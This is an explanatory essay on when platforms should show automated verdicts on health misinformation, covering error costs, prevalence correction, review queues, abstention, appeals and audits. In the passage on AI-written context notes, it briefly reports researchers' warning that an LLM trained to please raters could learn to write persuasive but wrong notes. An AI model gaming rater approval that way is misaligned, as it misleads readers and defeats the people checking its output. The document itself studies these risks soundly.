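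Later research found an effect in the opposite direction. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024), in which fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation reduced people's belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. Hoes and colleagues tested broader interventions than labels on individual posts, so their results don't refute the implied truth effect. Both effects could occur at once. If some readers trusted unlabelled posts more and others became suspicious of all posts, an average over all readers might show no change.

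Labels on some false health posts can change how much readers believe the unlabelled ones. To measure this, a tester can show one group a feed of true and false posts without labels, and a second group the same feed with labels on half of the false posts. The tester then compares the two groups' belief in the posts that are unlabelled in both feeds, separately for true and false posts. If belief in both kinds is higher in the group that saw labels, readers are treating the absence of a label as approval. If it is lower for both kinds, the labels have made readers more sceptical in general. A test that measures belief only in the labelled posts would miss both effects.

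A third group could see the same feed with "accurate" labels added to some of the true posts. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. In the headline experiment, human fact-checks helped mainly by confirming true headlines. Labelling some true posts as accurate could also make the unlabelled ones look unchecked instead of approved. But wrongly labelling a fake cure "accurate" might do more harm than leaving it unlabelled, so the experiment should include some of these errors.

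## Deciding whether to show a verdict

Before using test results to decide whether to show a verdict, an operator has to weigh two kinds of error. Labelling an accurate post "false" can put a patient off a treatment and penalise the post's author. Leaving a false post unlabelled can let it go on misleading people. If wrong labels do more harm than missed posts, the operator needs to require higher confidence from the classifier before showing a verdict.

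### A threshold based on costs

Let p be the probability that a post is false. A "false" label does damage if the post is sound, so showing one has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong label. Withholding it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Showing the verdict is the cheaper choice when:

p > cost of a wrong label / (cost of a wrong label + cost of a miss)

If a wrong label is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold for showing a verdict is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The invented turmeric post scored 0.83, so it would get no verdict. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the post would get a verdict.

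The "cost of a miss" is the harm a label would have prevented. If labels prevent only half the harm of a false post, the 1 in the calculation becomes 0.5 and the threshold rises to 9 / 9.5, or about 0.95.

The harm a wrong label does depends on what the label triggers. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, updated in April 2025, a post outside the United States that fact-checkers rate false gets a notice, may reach fewer people and can't appear in ads. If an account keeps posting such content, Meta ranks all its posts lower for 90 days, and Pages can no longer earn money. A wrong label with those consequences is much worse than a wrong note that affects nothing else. The harm from a miss varies too. An operator might treat a wrong label as nine times as bad as a miss for posts about detox teas, but only as bad as a miss for posts that tell people with diabetes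 to stop taking insulin. No test can determine these ratios, so the operator should write them down and check whether other plausible values would change the decision.

A verdict can also crowd out readers' own judgement. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who form private impressions but can also follow the crowd or an AI indicator. When both kinds of wrong outcome are equally bad, having people follow the AI is worthwhile only if its accuracy exceeds q² / (1 − 2q + 2q²), where q is the accuracy of one person's impression. For q = 0.7, the AI must be more than 84% accurate. The required accuracy rises towards 100% as amplifying a falsehood becomes more harmful. The model simplifies how real readers behave, but it explains how an AI that is more accurate than any single reader can still make the group less accurate.

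### Correcting scores for prevalence

The threshold applies to the probability that a post in the live stream is false, which a classifier calibrated on balanced data overstates when false posts are rare. Odds make the correction simple:

corrected odds = odds from the score × odds of a false post in the stream / odds in the calibration data

In balanced data, where half the posts are false, a score of 0.95 means the odds that a post is false are 19 to 1. If only 5% of posts in a stream are false, the odds before scoring are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds for the same score are then 19 × 1/19 = 1, which is a 0.50 probability that the post is false.

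| Share of posts that are false | What a score of 0.95 becomes | Score needed for a corrected 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.900 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.994 |
| 3% | 0.37 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.999 |

The correction for prevalence assumes that false posts in the stream resemble false posts in the calibration data, and that the same is true of accurate posts. This assumption fails when researchers choose unusually clear or difficult posts for calibration. Calibrating on a random sample from the stream is safer, if the operator can label enough posts. The resulting scores already account for prevalence and need no further correction.

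### One million health posts

Suppose a platform receives one million health posts, 3% of them false, and its classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99:

| | Flagged | Left unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 24,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Not false | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 33,700 | 966,300 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is 98.4% accurate, but of the 33,700 posts it flags, it is right about 24,000, a precision of 71%. To reach 95% precision at the same recall, it could wrongly flag only about 1,260 posts. That means wrongly flagging about one sound post in 770 instead of one in 100, a specificity of about 0.9987.

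The next table counts each miss as 1 and each wrong label as either 9 or 1:

| Choice | Wrong labels | Misses | Cost at nine to one | Cost at one to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label nothing | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Label every flag, specificity 0.99 | 9,700 | 6,000 | 93,300 | 15,700 |
| Label every flag, specificity 0.9987 | 1,261 | 6,000 | 17,349 | 7,261 |

If a wrong label is nine times as bad as a miss, labelling every post the original classifier flags does about three times as much damage as labelling nothing. If the two errors are equally bad, it halves the damage. The two choices break even when a wrong label is about 2.5 times as bad as a miss, so people who agree on every test result could still disagree about launching the system if they weigh the errors differently.

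An operator usually can't raise specificity without losing recall. Suppose a higher threshold gives 95% precision but reduces recall to 0.50. The classifier would then label 15,000 false posts, miss another 15,000, and wrongly label about 790 sound ones. If each wrongly labelled sound post counts as much as nine missed false posts, the weighted error total is about 22,100, which is still better than the 30,000 from labelling nothing.

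A small test can't confirm a specificity of 0.9987. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged none of 1,000 sound posts, the 95% confidence interval would extend down to 0.996. The operator can learn more by checking a random sample of flagged posts from the live stream. If 190 of 200 are false, the 95% confidence interval for precision is 91% to 97%.

### What each option requires

A visible verdict is the most demanding use of a classifier. The costs in this table are invented, with a miss again counted as 1:

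| Option | Assumed cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visible verdict | 9 if the post is sound | 0.90 |
| Context note with sources | 3 if the post is sound | 0.75 |
| Lower ranking until someone checks | 1 if the post is sound | 0.50 |
| Human review queue | 0.1 for every post reviewed | 0.10 |
| Verdict copied from a finished fact-check | 9 if the post is sound | 0.90 for the match and the fact-check together |
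| No action | 1 if the post is false | None |

With an average probability of 71%, the 33,700 flagged posts justify review or a temporary loss of reach, but not a note or a verdict. Some posts will have much higher probabilities and could individually qualify for a note or a verdict.

Reviewing all 33,700 flagged posts in a queue would take about 2,800 hours at five minutes each. If reviewers are right 95% of the time, whether the flag is correct or wrong, they will confirm 22,800 correct flags and 485 wrong ones. Precision then rises from 71% to 98%, while recall falls only from 80% to 76%. The gain will be smaller if reviewers see the classifier's score and defer to it.

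Platforms can limit a post's spread during review. According to a May 2024 copy of TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation*, moderators look for the post's claim in a database of earlier fact-checks and send new claims to outside fact-checkers. TikTok may keep the post out of its main feed in the meantime. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, Meta may temporarily rank posts lower outside the United States when its software predicts that they are misinformation, but it adds a notice only after people have rated the post or a nearly identical one.

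Meta generally doesn't copy a notice to posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change in phrasing can make a false claim true. "Vitamin D prevents fractures" and "vitamin D with calcium prevents fractures in care homes" need different evidence. If 95% of matches between posts and fact-checked claims are right, and 98% of the fact-checks are right, then about 93% of the copied verdicts are right. If only 90% of matches are right, that falls to 88%, below the threshold. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users might vote against a match separately from the note itself, which would show the operator whether the match or the note had failed.

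A context note can explain what is wrong with a post and link to evidence, so a mistaken note may do less damage than a mistaken label of "false". On X, human raters also screen the drafts, so X can admit AI writers even though most of their notes never appear. Miller and colleagues report that, of a new writer's last 50 notes, at least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. Another model checks that the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

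Li, De and colleagues warn that an LLM trained to please raters could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, and that too many drafts could overwhelm the raters. A platform that displays health notes without human screening would need to test their accuracy as strictly as it tests verdicts.

Taking no action is the right response to most questions, jokes and personal stories, and to claims that no evidence can settle. It also suits topics on which the operator has too few labelled posts to estimate the classifier's precision.

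Two classifiers with the same accuracy can suit different uses. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (July 2026), a study of breast-cancer videos on TikTok, compared models with human labels on 50 videos. The models listed as Mini and Nano were both 88% accurate, but Mini had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.68, while Nano scored 0.84 on both. Mini looks better for visible verdicts and Nano for a review queue. However, this result doesn't justify showing Mini's verdicts, because those rates imply that it flagged only 13 videos, and the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from 77% to 100%.

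### When to give no verdict

Abstention lets a classifier answer only when it is confident. Coverage is the share of claims it answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) defines the accuracy–coverage curve, which shows how the two change as the confidence threshold moves. Here is an invented example with 1,000 claims, starting with the most confident answers:

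| Claims answered | Coverage | Correct | Selective accuracy | Accuracy on the claims just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40% | 392 | 98% | 98% |
| 600 | 60% | 576 | 96% | 184 / 200 = 92% |
| 800 | 80% | 736 | 92% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 850 | 85% | 114 / 200 = 57% |

An operator who requires 90% accuracy should stop near 60% coverage. Selective accuracy is still 92% at 80% coverage, but only because the better answers raise the average. The last 200 of those answers are only 80% accurate.

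Abstention helps only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested this with six language models, including GPT-5.2. Their system splits a claim into conditions, checks each against the evidence and abstains when the evidence gives no clear signal. They report that abstaining often halved the error rate. But on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, all six models had higher error rates when they answered 80% of the questions than when they answered all of them. GPT-5.2's error rate rose from 65.0% to 65.6%. Any benefit came only after the system had declined many more questions.

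The results on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, can't show whether the system separates true claims from false ones. A version of the system that skipped the evidence and always gave a noncommittal answer scored 100%, which could happen only if every scored claim had the label "not enough information".

A selective system also needs a comparison with the same model answering everything. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, gave 95 claims from medicine and seven other areas to GPT-5.4:

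| System | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, must answer | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Several tools, may abstain | 87 | 2 | 6 |

The selective system was 97.8% accurate on the claims it answered, with two errors. Ordinary search also made two errors but answered every claim, and Yang acknowledges that search was stronger overall. With so few errors, the test is too small to show that abstention never helps.

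*Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a system that answers medical questions. A simple confidence threshold let through 98.7% of the important claims, and 4.2% of those lacked support. A fuller set of checks let through 96.2%, and 1.0% of those lacked support. For every 1,000 important claims, the fuller checks let through about 25 fewer claims overall and 32 fewer unsupported ones. These results come from development data with approximate labels, so a live system may do worse.

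Disagreement between models is another possible reason not to show a verdict. Pessianzadeh and colleagues kept only the cancer posts that both GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash had flagged. If a platform showed verdicts only on posts that both models flagged, 65% of the posts flagged by at least one model would get no verdict, and both models could still be wrong about the rest.

Abdaljalil and colleagues assign no penalty to abstention, which is reasonable for a research assistant but not for a platform where the post stays up. Sending uncertain posts to human review reduces the harm from abstaining. Suppose reviewers are always right, and the penalties are 0.1 for a review, 1 for missing a false post, and 9 for labeling a true post false. If p is the probability that a post is false, leaving it alone has the lowest expected penalty when p is below 0.10. An automatic verdict has the lowest expected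 penalty only when 9 × (1 − p) is less than 0.1, which means p is above 0.989. Posts in between should go to a reviewer. Without the option of review, the threshold for an automatic verdict would be 0.90.

Each topic needs its own score threshold because prevalence and accuracy vary between topics. Suppose 0.45% of posts in one cancer forum are false and 2.18% in another. For a post to have a 0.90 probability of being false after correcting for prevalence, a classifier calibrated on balanced data must give it a score of 0.9995 in the first forum and 0.9975 in the second. Few test sets are large enough to distinguish between these scores. When false posts are this rare, sending posts to a review queue is usually better than showing a verdict.

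### Appeals

The author of a post can contest a label only if the notice explains it. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* records a TikTok misinformation case in which automated measures found the violation and helped make the decision. The explanation describes TikTok's general rule on misinformation. A more useful notice would quote the claim, link to the evidence, give the date of the verdict and say whether a person had checked it. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review any appeal, and an appeal about a medical claim may need a clinician to review it.

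Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one that covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It hears complaints about posts that platforms left up as well as those they removed, so a reader can challenge a post that the classifier missed.

eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested internally. Outside bodies overturned 52% of the disputes they resolved. These figures cover every kind of content, and people tend to contest decisions they think are wrong, so neither is an error rate for all decisions. In the one-million-post example, if a tenth of the 9,700 wrongly labelled authors appealed and all of them won, 8,730 wrong labels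 would remain.

Removing a wrong label doesn't undo its effect on people who have already seen it. Aïmeur and colleagues argue that a platform that reverses a classification should inform the users who saw the original error. To do this, the platform has to record who saw each verdict, and it should keep that record no longer than necessary.

### Random audits and changes in guidance

Random audits find errors that nobody appeals. The operator should sample flagged and unflagged posts separately and have experts label both without seeing the classifier's verdict. Unflagged posts are harder to audit because few of them are false. In the one-million-post example, a random 1,000 of them would contain about six false posts. Even if the number of correct flags were known exactly, the estimate of recall would range from 66% to 90%. Sampling more of the posts that scored just below the threshold,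 then weighting the results to match the stream, usually gives a more precise estimate.

Company-wide accuracy figures are a poor substitute for health-specific ones because they can hide a high error rate on health claims. The European Commission says that providers' yearly reports should include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. According to TikTok's report for the second half of 2025, covered in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, 97.6% of its automated decisions later proved accurate. That figure covers decisions under all of TikTok's rules. If health claims made up 1% of those decisions and only 71% of the health decisions were right, the overall figure would be 0.3 points lower than if health decisions were as accurate as the rest.

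A change in medical guidance should trigger an immediate audit. In a July 2026 copy of its *Medical misinformation policy*, YouTube defines misinformation as content that contradicts local health authorities, and warns that policy updates may lag behind new guidance. The December 2024 version also referred to World Health Organization guidance and had a separate category for "denial misinformation", but YouTube has since removed both. A classifier tested against the older policy may be wrong under the new one even if the medical evidence hasn't changed.

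Editing an LLM's instructions may not be enough to make it follow a new policy. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) asked two small open models to remove or allow 500 claims from PUBHEALTH, first without a policy and then with one. When told to remove contested or unverified claims, Llama-3.1-8B reversed only 10.2% of its original decisions to allow a claim, while Mistral-7B reversed 67.4%. Further training raised Llama's figure to 45.2% but lowered Mistral's to 49.5%.

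The 10.2% makes Llama look more resistant to the policy change than it was. Barreto and colleagues counted every claim that the model had originally allowed as a conflict with the stricter policy, although that policy also allows claims with mainstream support. About half of PUBHEALTH's claims are labelled true, so many of Llama's unchanged decisions were probably correct. The difference between the two models is still a good reason to test every update. After each one, an operator can test the classifier on pairs of claims, one matching the old advice and one matching the new, and suspend verdicts on the topic until the classifier passes. The operator also has to recheck the verdicts that readers can already see.

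### The case for showing verdicts

Speed is the main advantage of automated verdicts, because human-written notes often appear after most of a post's engagement has happened. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, wrote in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that delays and the small number of published notes raise "serious doubts" about how well notes can address misinformation linked to harm. The Board had little data on Meta's own programme and relied partly on research into similar ones.

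Automation also covers claims that people would never find time to check. Li, De and colleagues expect LLMs to address many niche claims that human note writers miss. On a post about a rare disease, an automatic verdict may be the only one a patient sees.

Wrong verdicts spread as fast as correct ones, and classifiers have the least test data on niche claims. A platform can respond quickly without a verdict by ranking a suspect post lower until someone checks it. However, authors may not know that their posts have been ranked lower, so they can't appeal. Notifying the author and setting a time limit on the lower ranking would make it fairer.

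For the most dangerous claims, a label may be too weak a response. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, says that Meta still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm. Removal requires a judgement about harm as well as truth, and a veracity classifier assesses only truth.

### The case against

One objection to showing a verdict is that the example classifier would label 9,700 accurate posts false, including some by doctors correcting a rumour or patients describing side effects. The operator can address much of this objection by raising the threshold so that fewer posts are labelled, but this doesn't help if the remaining errors fall mostly on one group or kind of post.

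Readers can also trust a verdict more than they should. "False" suggests that someone investigated, when a program may only have calculated a probability above 0.9. A "true" verdict can mislead if the system checked only that someone made the claim. Aïmeur and colleagues give the example of a celebrity who says that turmeric cures COVID-19. A system could confirm that the celebrity said this without checking whether turmeric cures the disease. Showing the exact claim, the source and the date makes such mistakes easier to spot, but it won't protect readers who never open the source.

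Contested medical claims are the hardest problem, because better software can't supply missing evidence. One post that Joseph and colleagues studied contained a claim about combining grapefruit with oxcarbazepine, an epilepsy drug. No randomised trial had examined the combination in people with epilepsy, and one might not be feasible. A classifier that labelled the claim "false" would treat the lack of trials as evidence against it, and a patient might ignore a real risk.

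That is a good reason to withhold verdicts on such claims, but not on all medical claims. YouTube's policy lists turpentine and black salve among treatments that carry an inherent risk of severe harm or death, and it prohibits claims that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. An operator could have clinicians keep a dated list of claims like these and allow automatic verdicts only on posts that closely match one. Local health authorities can be wrong or disagree, so each entry should cite the evidence as well as their guidance.
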